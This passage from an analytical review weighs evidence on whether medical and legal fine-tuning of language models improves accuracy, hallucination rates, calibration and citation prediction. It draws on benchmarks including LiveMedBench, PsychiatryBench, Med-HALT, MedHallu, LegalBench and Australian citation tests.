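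Even the large OpenBioLLM-70B did worse than Llama 3 70B at listing a patient's current problems from the notes. On a scale of 0 to 100 for how well the medical terms in the list matched those in a reference list, OpenBioLLM-70B scored 17.7 and Llama 3 70B scored 29.1. The two were about equal at choosing a diagnosis from a list of options, so the medical training appears to have made the model worse at summarising without making it better at diagnosis.

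Recently published cases don't stay new for long. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, therefore built a test that adds cases every week. They collect questions that doctors have answered on four online medical forums, two in English and two in Chinese. Language models turn each discussion into a case, check the doctor's advice against published evidence, and write a list of things a good answer should or shouldn't contain. Each criterion has a weight of up to 10 points, positive or negative, and a model's score for a case is:

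score = points for all criteria the answer meets ÷ points available for the positive criteria

If penalties push the total below zero, the score is zero. The first version had 2,756 cases, and GPT-5.2 scored highest among 38 models, at 39.2%.

Yan and colleagues compared each model's score on all the cases with its score on cases that appeared after its training data ended. Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on the later cases, which they interpret as a sign of contamination and outdated knowledge. The test can't fully separate these two causes, or rule out that the later cases were harder. When the researchers gave six of the models documents to consult on cases from January 2026, all six improved, which suggests outdated knowledge explains part of the drop. The drops were fairly small, and the largest they report was 3.99%, for Kimi K2.

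The general models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 had the two highest scores. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6%, ahead of some general models such as Gemini 3 Pro (18.3%). The 27-billion-weight MedGemma scored only 5.9%. Yan and colleagues note that it nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.4%), and conclude that medical training makes good use of a small model's size. Their own results give reason to doubt this, because the general model Qwen3-14B scored 15.4% with about half as many weights as MedGemma. They did not pair medical models with their base models, so their ranking can't show what medical training added to any of them. The automatic grading is also imperfect. On a sample of 50 cases, its scores had a correlation of 0.54 with those of two physicians, where 1 would be perfect.

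The study may also help explain why training a model on medical text so often fails to improve it. An AI grader sorted the causes of failure in the 100 worst answers from each of six leading models. In 35–48% of these answers, the model had ignored or failed to use details about the patient. In another 22–32%, it had applied a guideline too rigidly. Gaps in knowledge accounted for no more than 8%. Smaller models may benefit more from extra facts, however. Providing documents raised Qwen3-14B's score on the January cases from 8.7% to 15.5%, but GPT-5.2's only from 36.8% to 37.2%.

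### MedGemma against much larger models

MedGemma did far better on a test of psychiatry. *PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,188 questions from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks, covering eleven kinds of task, including diagnosis, treatment plans and multiple-choice exams. For open-ended questions, another language model rated how closely each answer matched the book's answer. The 27-billion-weight MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro (80.2%) and DeepSeek-R1 (80.4%), which has 671 billion weights. GPT-5 had the highest average, 84.5%.

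MedGemma did especially well on one set of multiple-choice questions, scoring 87.4% to GPT-5's 87.1%. A hospital that has to keep records on its own computers could run MedGemma on much cheaper hardware than DeepSeek-R1 needs, so a gap of 2 points might be acceptable. But on a separate set of exam questions, MedGemma scored 69.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.4%. MedGemma also did poorly on questions that require matching several cases to a shared list of similar options, scoring 72.5% to GPT-5's 89.1%.

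Fouda and colleagues conclude that medical training gives MedGemma an advantage in tasks that depend on precise knowledge. They cite its score for assigning specific disorders to a case, which was 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly added disorders. The next best model scored 0.52. The 0.69 needs checking, because MedGemma scored lower (0.55) at naming the broad category of a disorder. All 14 other models in the main comparison did better on categories than on specific disorders, as one would expect. MedGemma's two scores may have been swapped in the table. If so, it still leads on specific disorders, but by 0.03 rather than 0.17.

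It is also unclear how much of MedGemma's overall result comes from medical training, because Fouda and colleagues didn't test Gemma 3. QwQ-32B, a general model of similar size, averaged 78.1%, almost the same as MedGemma. The study shows at most that some models of around 30 billion weights can come close to much larger ones on textbook psychiatry, with or without medical training.

### Gains in German

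The clearest gains on text questions come from a study whose base models had probably been trained on much less of the relevant material. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, wanted small models that German hospitals could run on their own computers. Medical text in German is scarce, so they looked for it in a general web crawl. They had a language model label about 260,000 documents as medical or not, used the labels to train a much smaller classifier, and ran that classifier on all 428 million German documents. This left 7.3 million medical documents with 5.1 billion words.

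They continued pretraining three general models on this text. Such training weakens a model's ability to follow instructions, so they then merged each new model with its original, combining the two sets of weights into one with values in between, in the hope of keeping the strengths of both. The table gives average accuracy on four German medical tests, with a standard error of about 1.5 to 1.7 points on each figure.

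| Base model | Before | After medical training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

The two small models improved by more than 6 points, which is too much to attribute to chance, but the large model's 3-point improvement could be due to chance. BioMistral, an earlier Mistral 7B further trained on mainly English medical articles, averaged only 43.6% on the same German tests, or 48.2% after merging.

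Doll and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini choose between pairs of answers to open-ended questions. The merged Qwen model beat its own base model 66% of the time. Its win rate against the general 24-billion-weight Mistral rose from 9% to 31%, so it still lost most comparisons with a model about three times its size. The merged version of the 24-billion-weight model did worse than its base in these comparisons, despite slightly higher test scores. Doll and colleagues suspect this is partly because they had not adjusted the merging method for larger models.

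The training also had side effects. In a check of 216 answers from each model, the merged Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207, compared with 12 before. That would make it useless to most German patients, whatever its exam score. The Qwen model did not have this problem. It also made fewer typing errors than before, while Mistral 7B made more. Both small models left out less but became wordier, perhaps because medical web pages are wordy.

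The gains warrant some caution because one of the four tests and the open-ended questions were machine translations of American exam questions, and no doctors rated the answers. The training text was both German and medical, so practice in German might also explain part of the improvement. However, Doll and colleagues compared their medical text with unfiltered text, and report that this confirmed the value of choosing medical documents.

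### When gains appear

Size alone doesn't predict how much a model will gain. The German results suggest that small models benefit more, but MedGemma's gains on MedQA were about the same at both sizes, and on the unseen MedXpertQA questions the larger model gained much more. The strength of the base model is a better but imperfect guide. When Jeong and colleagues ran exam-type tests after further training, the medical models made from Llama 3 were among those that won least often, while most of those made from the older Llama 2 won 75% of the time. But in German, Qwen2.5 7B started 9 points ahead of Mistral 7B and gained nearly as much.

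Gaps in the base model's training explain more of the pattern. General models are trained on a great deal of English medical text but far fewer X-rays and pathology slides, which hospitals don't usually put on the web. MedGemma's largest gains are on such images. Google tested the 4-billion-weight model on two public collections of chest X-rays that Google had kept out of training. The scores, which balance missed findings against false alarms on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 32.6 to 48.1 on one and from 32.0 to 50.1 on the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger general model, scored 37.0 and 39.2.

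MedGemma 1.5, a 2026 model with 4 billion weights, shows the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar material. Google trained it with continued pretraining, distillation and reinforcement learning, and added scans, whole pathology slides and laboratory reports to the data. On MRI scans, it identified conditions with 64.7% accuracy, compared with 51.1% for its base model and 55.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model trained partly by reinforcement learning can therefore clearly beat its base, although Google doesn't separate the effect of that stage from the others. The test scans came from the same network of clinics as the training scans, so the gain might be smaller at another hospital.

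The gain from medical fine-tuning may be smaller on documents from a new source. MedGemma 1.5 scored between 7 and 23 points higher than Gemma 3 at extracting results from laboratory reports of the kinds it had trained on. On a public set from elsewhere, it scored 2 points higher, though that set had only 14 reports.

The newer training hasn't changed much on written clinical notes, where Jeong and colleagues found little benefit. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* includes a test of 962 questions about patients' notes that Google didn't use in training. MedGemma 1.5 got 80.4% right and Gemma 3 4B got 78.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 27-billion-weight models scored 90.7% and 90.3%.

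A newer general model can do better than a specialised one on some medical tasks. Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of the same size as MedGemma 1.5, scored 90.6% on those questions about notes, 10 points more than MedGemma. It also led on MedQA, by 76.8% to 69.1%. But on the first of the two X-ray collections, MedGemma scored 48.2 and Qwen 33.5. A clinic with room for only one small model would therefore do better with Qwen for reading notes and with MedGemma for reading chest X-rays.

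## Whether medical fine-tuning reduces hallucination and overconfidence

Higher accuracy on medical tests doesn't guarantee fewer false statements, because a wrong answer lowers accuracy no more than declining to answer does. In a hypothetical example, a base model gets 50 of 100 questions right, declines 30 and gets 20 wrong. After medical training, it gets 60 right, declines 5 and gets 35 wrong. Its accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, but it makes 15 more false statements. If a right answer earned one point, declining earned none and a wrong answer lost three, its score would fall from −10 to −45.

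Exam results can also be a poor guide to the long answers that patients need. *K-QA* (2024) tested models on a benchmark of real patients' questions. MedAlpaca, an early medical model meant for conversation, did worst both at covering what physicians considered important and at avoiding hallucinations. *K-QA* attributes this to a mismatch between exams with short answers and questions that need long ones.

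### General and medical models compared

The figures often quoted against medical models come from a comparison of seven general models and four medical ones. The median general model gave responses free of hallucination 76.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the median medical model. The comparison used the medical definition described earlier, under which an error counts as a hallucination only if it could alter a clinical decision.

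The seven tasks came from a benchmark called Med-HALT. In three, which test reasoning, the model has to judge whether a suggested answer is right, notice that none of the options is correct, or recognise a nonsensical question. The other four test memory of PubMed, for example by asking for the link to an article from its title. These four fit the definition poorly, because links and article numbers are arbitrary facts that a search would supply, and a wrong one would rarely alter a clinical decision.

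Med-HALT also has its own score:

score = (right answers − 0.25 × wrong answers) ÷ all questions

With this penalty, a guess gains points on average whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. The formula has no separate value for declining to answer, so it offers little reward for admitting ignorance.

The gap between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance. The reported test statistic implies that the general model did better than the medical one in 27 of the 28 possible pairings, which gives p = 0.012. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reports the same medians with p < 0.001, but that test can't produce a value below 0.006 when comparing seven models with four.

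It is much less clear that medical training caused the gap. The general models included GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, large commercial systems, some built for extended reasoning. The medical models included PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca-13B, both built from early Llama models, and the newer but still small MedGemma. The researchers did not test the medical models' own base models, so the two groups differed in size, age and reasoning ability as well as medical training.

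*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) comes closer to separating these factors, because its four models are all of similar size.

| Model | Base model | Hallucination rate, all questions | Rate on MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | Llama 7B | 57.3% | 74.6% |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 55.7% | 74.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (general) | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 29.4% |

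The general model did far better, so size can't explain the whole gap. But the rates fall with each newer base model, and Meta had also tuned the general model to follow instructions. The questions came from exam sets and PubMedQA, so these rates are probably close to plain error rates. Random guessing among four options would be wrong 75% of the time, so PMC-LLaMA and Meditron did hardly better than chance on MedQA.

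This also casts doubt on a claim in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*. The paper reports that medical and general models hardly differ in general performance, at 88.7% and 85.2%, and concludes that the gap between them is specific to hallucination. But a group that includes PMC-LLaMA could hardly average 88.7%, so the performance and hallucination figures probably come from different sets of models. If they came from the same models, they would be good evidence that medical training adds both knowledge and hallucinations.

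Reasoning ability probably accounts for part of the gap. In the 11-model study, asking models to think step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 87.6% to more than 97%. Physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining hallucinations to mistakes about causes or the order of events rather than to missing knowledge. But in *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) found that the same instruction lowered MedGemma's accuracy by 5.7% compared with answering directly.

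Tests with medical images show a similar pattern between models of equal size. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) used 1,000 image questions, three-quarters of them misleading in some way. MedGemma 4B got 27.0% right, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B got 64.2%. On ordinary questions, MedGemma scored 51.2% and Qwen3-VL 64.8%, but on questions with a false premise, they scored 2.4% and 74.8%. Qwen3-VL isn't MedGemma's base model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of medical training.

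### A medical model's confidence

Comparing models from the same family removes most of the differences in size and age. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained on medical material. They gave both models terms from patients' notes. In one task, the model chose a term's definition from five options. In the other, it decided whether a word was jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand.

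| Task | Questions | Random guessing | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the definition | 1,495 | 20% | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Decide whether the word is jargon | 2,990 | 50% | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The difference on definitions could be chance, but the difference on jargon is too large to be. UltraMedical got 368 jargon questions wrong that Llama got right, all but one by calling an ordinary word jargon. Llama got 197 wrong that UltraMedical got right, and nearly all of Llama's errors were calling jargon an ordinary word.

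Calling "tablet" jargon isn't a hallucination, and at worst it might give a patient a needless explanation. UltraMedical's overconfidence is more worrying. On both tasks, it was right less often than its confidence implied, especially when its confidence was high, while Llama was better calibrated. On jargon questions that UltraMedical got wrong and Llama got right, UltraMedical's score for the wrong answer exceeded its score for the right one by 3.04 on average. In the reverse case, Llama's margin was 1.64. With two options, these margins correspond to about 95% and 84% confidence in the wrong answer.

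Keng and Sun then looked for what had changed inside the model. They broke down its score for each answer into contributions from its attention heads and feed-forward blocks:

score for an answer = Σ (weight of component × contribution of component)

The weights are all 1 in the original model. The researchers measured how accurate each component would be if it decided the answer alone, and ranked the components of both models. The rankings agreed fairly closely, at 0.72 for definitions and 0.59 for jargon on a scale where 1 means an identical order. Removing each model's 20 best components reduced it to guessing on definitions, and removing the components that ranked highest in the other model had about the same effect.

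These results suggest that UltraMedical's knowledge of medical terms is stored in much the same places as Llama's. The difference is that some components have more influence in UltraMedical, including ones that favour the answer "jargon". To test this, Keng and Sun froze both models and used practice questions to learn better weights for the components. UltraMedical's accuracy on jargon rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, about halfway to Llama's original score. Llama's accuracy fell by one point.

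The procedure reduced the weight of one attention head in UltraMedical almost to zero, and the model then correctly interpreted "tablet" as an ordinary word. The same head was among the most accurate at choosing definitions. Emphasizing a component more can therefore help with one medical task and cause confident errors in another.

The method captures only each component's direct effect on the answer, not its influence on later components. The study covers a single pair of models. Keng and Sun acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of medical fine-tuning from the effects of UltraMedical's particular data and training procedure. They tried to train a controlled version, but it wasn't reliable enough to use.

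### Recognising false answers and saying "not sure"

UltraMedical looks better on a test of whether models can recognise false medical answers. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MedHallu*, took 10,000 questions based on PubMed abstracts and had a general model write a hallucinated answer to each one. Other models then had to tell these from the true answers. The main score combines precision, the share of flagged answers that were hallucinated, with recall, the share of hallucinated answers that the model flagged:

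F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Nine general models averaged an F1 score of 0.533 at detecting hallucinated answers, and four medical models averaged 0.522. The general average excludes GPT-4o, which scored 0.737, because of its size. Neither average is good, since a model that flagged every answer would score 0.67 if half of the answers were hallucinated.

UltraMedical scored 0.619 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.522, but UltraMedical's precision was lower, at 0.657 compared with 0.791. These figures imply that UltraMedical flagged about 59% of the hallucinated answers and Llama about 39%. Assuming again that half of the answers were hallucinated, both models would have judged about 64% of all answers correctly. Despite its medical training, UltraMedical was no better than Llama at telling true answers from false ones, but it flagged more answers as hallucinated, which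 may be useful when a doctor checks every flagged answer.

The test also counts errors other than invented facts as hallucinations. In 76% of the hallucinated answers, the fault was a misinterpretation of the question. In one example, the question is whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the answer describes vitamin C as a water-soluble vitamin, which is true but irrelevant.

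When Pandit and colleagues gave the models relevant background knowledge, the general models' average score rose to 0.784 and the medical models' to only 0.660. They suggest that the medical models gained less because they already had specialised knowledge. If so, the medical models should have done better than the general ones without the added background, but on average they did not. OpenBioLLM-8B accounts for much of the gap. Its score fell from 0.484 to 0.424 with the added background, while the other three medical models averaged 0.739.

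The researchers also let the models answer "not sure". A selection of the results shows how differently the models used this option:

| Model | Questions answered with "not sure" available | F1 without the option | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.9% | 0.737 | 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27.9% | 0.619 | 0.762 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98.2% | 0.522 | 0.517 |
| UltraMedical (medical) | 69.7% | 0.619 | 0.585 |
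| BioMistral-7B (medical) | 99.2% | 0.570 | 0.565 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 99.7% | 0.484 | 0.488 |

Pandit and colleagues conclude that medical models rarely choose "not sure". BioMistral and OpenBioLLM do rarely choose it, but so do some general models, including Llama and GPT-4o mini. UltraMedical chose it for about 30% of the questions, far more often than Llama, yet its F1 fell. Apparently it did not reserve the option for the questions it was most likely to get wrong. Qwen2.5 14B used the option much more effectively, but someone else would have to check the 72% of answers it was not sure about.

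### Fine-tuning as such or what it rewards

Fine-tuning doesn't have to increase hallucination. Models made fewer false statements after training on their own filtered explanations of medical terms, and Gekhman and colleagues' model also made fewer after training to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions.

Fine-tuning can also make a model better at checking text. *CuraView* (2026) describes a system that compares discharge summaries with patients' records. In its main experiment, the best detector was Qwen3-14B, a general model fine-tuned to find hallucinations. The researchers then ran this detector on summaries that Meditron-7B, a medical model, had written for 25 patients. It flagged 45 of 154 sentences (29%) and classed 38 of the 45 as invented facts. No physician confirmed these judgments, and the researchers did not run the same test on Meditron's base model. Still, the detector's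 success in the main experiment suggests that a hospital might benefit more from fine-tuning a model to check summaries than from using a medical model to write them.

MedGemma's medical text training relied mostly on exam questions, which rarely contain a false premise. This could explain why MedGemma 4B almost never detected the false premises in Cao and Peng's image questions. The training data can't be the whole explanation, because MedGemma 27B answered 70.0% of those questions correctly. Larger models may be better at detecting false premises even after similar training.

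The evidence therefore points more to what the training rewards than to fine-tuning itself as the cause of hallucination, but it isn't conclusive. A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same medical questions. One copy would earn points only for right answers, while the other would also lose points for wrong ones and could decline to answer without penalty. If only the first copy hallucinated more than the base model, the reward would be the cause. If both did, the more likely cause would be the medical material, perhaps because learning new facts had disrupted old ones.

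A hospital choosing a medical model can ask the developer how many of the same questions the fine-tuned model and its base model each got right, got wrong and declined to answer.

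## Whether legal fine-tuning improves reasoning and citations

The danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin is the same in every hospital, and thousands of texts describe it. Legal answers depend much more on the court, the place and the date. A California Supreme Court ruling on state law binds California's lower courts but not Texas courts, and a later ruling or statute can override it.

Most precedents also appear rarely in the text that models learn from. *Evaluating LLM-based Approaches to Legal Citation Prediction* (Han, Burgess and Shareghi, 2024) collected 55,005 citations from judgments in New South Wales, Australia. These citations referred to 18,677 different cases, 54% of which appeared only once. Yet a lawyer has to name the right case, because a citation lets the reader check the rule and shows that it has a court's authority. A model may therefore reason well from a rule it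 has been given and still fail to name the case that established it.

### SaulLM, from 7 billion to 141 billion weights

The SaulLM models show what each stage of legal training can add. In *SaullM-7B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) built the first of them from the open model Mistral 7B. They gathered 94 billion tokens of English legal text, mostly from the US and Europe, and cut this to about 30 billion by removing duplicates and damaged text. They continued pretraining the model on this text, then fine-tuned it on 600,000 general instructions and a set of synthetic conversations about legal documents. They left out preference tuning because it had made no meaningful difference in early experiments.

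The continued pretraining made the model slightly better at predicting legal text. Its median perplexity on new legal documents was 8.69, compared with 9.20 for Mistral 7B. Perplexity is calculated from the loss:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

A model with a perplexity of 9 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among nine tokens.

Colombo and colleagues tested legal reasoning on LegalBench-Instruct, a version of the large benchmark LegalBench in which they simplified the prompts. Scores run from 0 to 1.

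| Model | LegalBench-Instruct score |
|---|---|
| SaulLM-7B, continued pretraining only | 0.38 |
| SaulLM-7B, then general instructions | 0.59 |
| SaulLM-7B, then general and legal instructions | 0.61 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, the best general model of that size | 0.55 |

Training on general instructions, which taught SaulLM-7B to answer questions, raised its score the most. Legal instructions added only 2 points. Without them, the model still scored 4 points higher than Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its legal pretraining could explain that lead, but so could the different instructions Mistral's developers used. SaulLM-7B was better than Mistral at spotting legal issues, recalling rules and interpreting text. It was worse at applying a rule to facts and reaching a conclusion, which Colombo and colleagues attribute to a lack of deductive reasoning in its training material.

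Because of that weakness, Colombo and colleagues added mathematics to the training text of the two larger models, which they built from the general models Mixtral-54B and Mixtral-141B. They also ran a fairer comparison this time, giving Mixtral-54B the same instructions and preference data as SaulLM-54B but no legal pretraining. SaulLM-54B scored about 7% higher and was ahead in all five task categories they compared. This is good evidence that continued pretraining helped, at least on this benchmark.

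Preference tuning raised the 54-billion-weight model's scores on most tasks in three categories and lowered them on most tasks in the other two. The drops on interpretation tasks often occurred because the model gave longer answers that the grading program couldn't parse. The 141-billion-weight model scored higher than the smaller one on most tasks, but it scored the same or lower on about a fifth of the tasks on conclusions, interpretation and rules.

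In 2024, the larger SaulLM models outscored GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on LegalBench-Instruct, though they were slightly worse than Llama 3 and Mixtral at following general instructions. Colombo and colleagues expected that training Llama 3 70B the same way might produce a better model than their best one. The results of legal fine-tuning therefore depend heavily on the general model available at the time, and general models have improved a great deal since 2024.

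### LegalBench in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranking with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The top 38 models were all general-purpose. This doesn't prove that legal models do worse, since those missing from the list may never have been tested. But the scores leave little room for legal training to show a benefit. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a cheap model in 38th place, was only 4.5 points behind the leader.

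These percentages aren't directly comparable with SaulLM's 0.61 because the prompts differ and Colombo and colleagues used balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on each possible answer. A model that always replies "yes" to yes-or-no questions scores 50% on that measure, however many of the right answers are "yes".

LegalBench has 162 tasks and more than 200,000 examples, covering six types of legal reasoning. In one example, a telemarketer tells a customer that $12 frisbees cost $10 each, and charges the customer $12. The model has to decide whether this violates the US Telemarketing Sales Rule. The question names the rule, so the model doesn't have to find it, and a correct "yes" earns full credit without any supporting case. Most of the tasks have similarly short answers. A high average is good evidence that a model can interpret legal language and apply rules, but weak evidence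 that it can do legal research, draft documents or advise a client who has left out a crucial fact.

The grading can also penalize a correct answer for its format. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, points out that the standard grader requires an exact match. If the expected answer to a trademark question is "fanciful", the reply "the mark is fanciful" gets no credit. Harvey made its own model answer in the required form, and Colombo and colleagues rewrote the prompts for a similar reason. Without such adjustments, fine-tuning can raise a LegalBench score just by teaching a model to give one-word answers.

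### Predicting citations in Australian judgments

Han and colleagues tested whether models could name the right authority. They took a sentence from a judgment that cited a case, along with the sentence before it, and removed the case's name. In one passage, the judge distinguished a genuine offer to compromise from a demand that the other side give in, and the model had to supply *Leichhardt Municipal Council v Green* [2004] NSWCA 341. The researchers kept 1,000 citations for testing and used the rest for training.

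Han and colleagues compared four general models and two versions of SaulLM with models they had fine-tuned for this task and with several search systems. The untuned models scored close to zero when they saw only the passage, so the researchers gave them a hint describing why the judge had cited the case. Another language model had written the hint after being given the full text of that case. The fine-tuned models got no hint.

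| Method | Right case named first |
|---|---|
| **Prompt only, with the hint** | |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15.5% |
| SaulLM-7B | 0.0% |
| SaulLM-54B | 2.0% |
| **Fine-tuned on citations, no hint** | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.2% |
| SaulLM-7B | 51.7% |
| **Search, no hint** | |
| Best search of full judgments | 14.9% |
| Best search of descriptions of why judges cited each case | 29.5% |
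| The same kind of search, with GPT-4o choosing from the top five | 42.9% |
| The same kind of search with an expanded query, and a fine-tuned model choosing | 52.1% |

SaulLM failed even though its training text included the collection that these judgments came from. That Australian collection was only 0.5 billion tokens, out of 94 billion for the 7-billion-weight model and about 520 billion for the larger one, and most of the cases would have appeared in it very few times. Continued pretraining also trains a model to predict every word of a judgment, and the name of a cited case is a tiny part of it, so a model can become better at predicting legal prose while learning almost nothing about which case supports which rule.

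Fine-tuning on citations focused the training on the link between the reason for a citation and the case cited. It used LoRA and ten passes through about 54,000 examples, in which the model had to write the reason before naming the case. Llama 3.1 8B reached 46.2% without extra legal pretraining, so most of the improvement must have come from the citation examples.

Legal pretraining may still have made citation tuning more effective. When Han and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on the 0.5 billion tokens of Australian law, its accuracy after citation tuning rose from 46.2% to 50.0%, though with 1,000 test questions that difference could be chance. The same two steps brought Mistral 7B to 52.0%, level with SaulLM-7B, which was built on the same base model and trained on far more legal text, mostly from other countries. This suggests that a developer working on one country's law gains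 little from adding other countries' law. However, Han and colleagues didn't tune plain Mistral 7B on the citations, so it is unclear how much either kind of pretraining improved its accuracy.

The average also combines very different results for famous and obscure cases. The fine-tuned SaulLM got every citation right for cases that appeared more than 100 times in the data, but fewer than 40% for cases that appeared 20 times or fewer. Lawyers are less likely to need help with the famous cases. General models also invent citations most often for obscure cases, and citation tuning didn't remove this pattern.

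Search limits the answer to the 18,677 real cases in the database, whereas a fine-tuned model can name a case that doesn't exist. Search worked about twice as well when the researchers indexed short descriptions of why judges had cited a case instead of the case's full text. Han and colleagues don't say whether they removed the descriptions that came from the test passages. If they didn't, the results for the descriptions are too high, especially for cases with only one citation.

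The top scores of about 52% also don't translate easily into a rate of bad citations. The test accepts only the case the judge chose, though another might support the same point equally well. But the researchers built the test from passages that did cite a case in their database. A lawyer may ask about a point that no such case supports, and the model would then need to report that it had found none.

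### Classifying sentences in court opinions

Fine-tuning works better when the sentence the model is given contains everything it needs. In *LAMUS*, Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) asked models to label sentences from Texas criminal appeals as fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other. For example, a sentence saying that the trial court was wrong to let the jury consider rape by threats is a conclusion. These labels could help a lawyer find the reasoning in a long opinion or check a summary of the opinion.

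A program that always answered "fact" would score 61.98%, because that share of the sentences were facts. The researchers prompted each model in several ways. The table gives results for a plain instruction and for one that asked the model to justify each label.

| Model | Plain instruction | With justification | After fine-tuning on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (general) | 65.38% | 75.89% | 85.32% |
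| SaulLM-54B (legal) | 67.39% | 72.80% | not tested |
| law-LLM (legal, 7 billion weights) | 60.12% | 28.75% | not tested |
| SaulLM-7B (legal) | 52.09% | 38.02% | not tested |
| LegalBERT (legal, 0.11 billion weights) | not tested | not tested | 81.30% |

The two smaller legal models did worse than the program that always answers "fact". SaulLM-54B only roughly matched Llama 3 8B, a general model less than a sixth its size. Wang and colleagues suggest that Llama followed instructions better. This fits the medical results, where further training often made models worse at giving a usable answer. But the study doesn't compare any legal model with the base model it was trained from, so it can't show what legal training did to SaulLM.

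After training on only 2,585 labelled sentences, Llama scored more than 9 points above its best prompted result. That gain is slightly inflated, because the researchers tried 36 combinations of settings and reported the one that scored highest on the test sentences. Their first fine-tuned version scored 80.37%, which is still higher than any prompted result. LegalBERT, an older and far smaller model trained on legal text, scored almost as well as the tuned Llama, so a court or publisher could do this work cheaply.

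Worked examples in the prompt were a poor substitute for training. Llama's accuracy fell from 67.23% with no examples to 53.94% with 100. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the examples, which described generic legal situations, and the test sentences, which came from Texas courts. Better-matched examples might have helped.

Even the tuned Llama performed unevenly, with F1 scores of 0.91 for facts, 0.71 for rules and 0.54 for analysis. People also find these categories hard to tell apart. The researchers estimate that 19.4% of the human labels were wrong before they revised them. A lawyer could use the model to find the facts of a case quickly, but should be wary of relying on it to separate what a court held from how it argued.

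### The case-law model OpenAI trained for Harvey

Harvey's founders began by testing GPT-3 on landlord and tenant questions from a Reddit forum, according to OpenAI's *Harvey*, an undated account of the two companies' work together. They showed the answers to lawyers, who said that for 86 of 100 questions they would have sent the answer to a client without editing it.

Case law research was harder. Harvey wanted a model that could answer a client's question thoroughly and cite its sources. The company first tried fine-tuning general models with tools available to any customer, then tried retrieval. Neither was good enough, so it worked with OpenAI on a custom version of GPT-4. They began with case law from Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, and expanded to the whole country, adding the equivalent of 10 billion tokens.

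Harvey then showed lawyers at ten of the largest law firms the custom model's and GPT-4's answers to the same questions. The lawyers preferred the custom model's answers 97% of the time. OpenAI also reports an 83% increase in factual responses, and quotes Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg as saying that the model doesn't make up cases and that every sentence is supported by the case it cites.

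The preference result is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't measure accuracy. Weinberg says the lawyers usually preferred the custom answer because it was longer, more complete and covered more relevant cases. Those are advantages in research, but a lawyer comparing two answers may not check every citation. OpenAI doesn't say how many questions it used or what counted as factual. An 83% increase could mean a rise from 50% to 91.5%, or from 10% to 18.3%.

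It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from changes to the weights. LawNext (2024), a legal technology news site, describes the case-law system as a combination of components. If the custom model could search for cases and GPT-4 couldn't, the lawyers were comparing two systems that differed in more than training.

A year later, Harvey was relying more on general models. In May 2025, it announced that it would use models from Anthropic and Google alongside OpenAI's (Harvey, 2025). Seven models, once adapted to Harvey's software, had outscored its system from the previous year on BigLaw Bench, the company's own benchmark of legal work. *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (Harvey, 2026) reports that general models kept improving, with scores on the benchmark rising from about 60% for GPT-4o and its contemporaries to 90% for GPT-5 and its contemporaries. *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design*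 (Grupen, 2026) adds that models have different strengths, and that using several protects customers if one provider has problems.

General models had learned much of the legal reasoning that Harvey once had to add. The evidence doesn't show that any of them had become better than Harvey's custom case-law model at finding cases. Harvey didn't mention that model in its 2025 announcement, and BigLaw Bench covers many other kinds of work.

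### Harvey's return to training

Harvey announced its own fine-tuned model, Harvey Tenet, on 20 August 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *又一家！美国法律AI公司放弃美国模型，转用Kimi K3* (2026). The base model is Kimi K3, an open-weight general model that already scored 86.21% on LegalBench in Vals AI's ranking.

This time Harvey used LoRA and reinforcement learning to teach the model to carry out long tasks rather than to add case law. It trained the model on about 1,750 simulated assignments, each with a short request from a law firm partner, a set of client files and an average of about 50 criteria for good work. The model searched the files and drafted a document, which another language model checked against the criteria.

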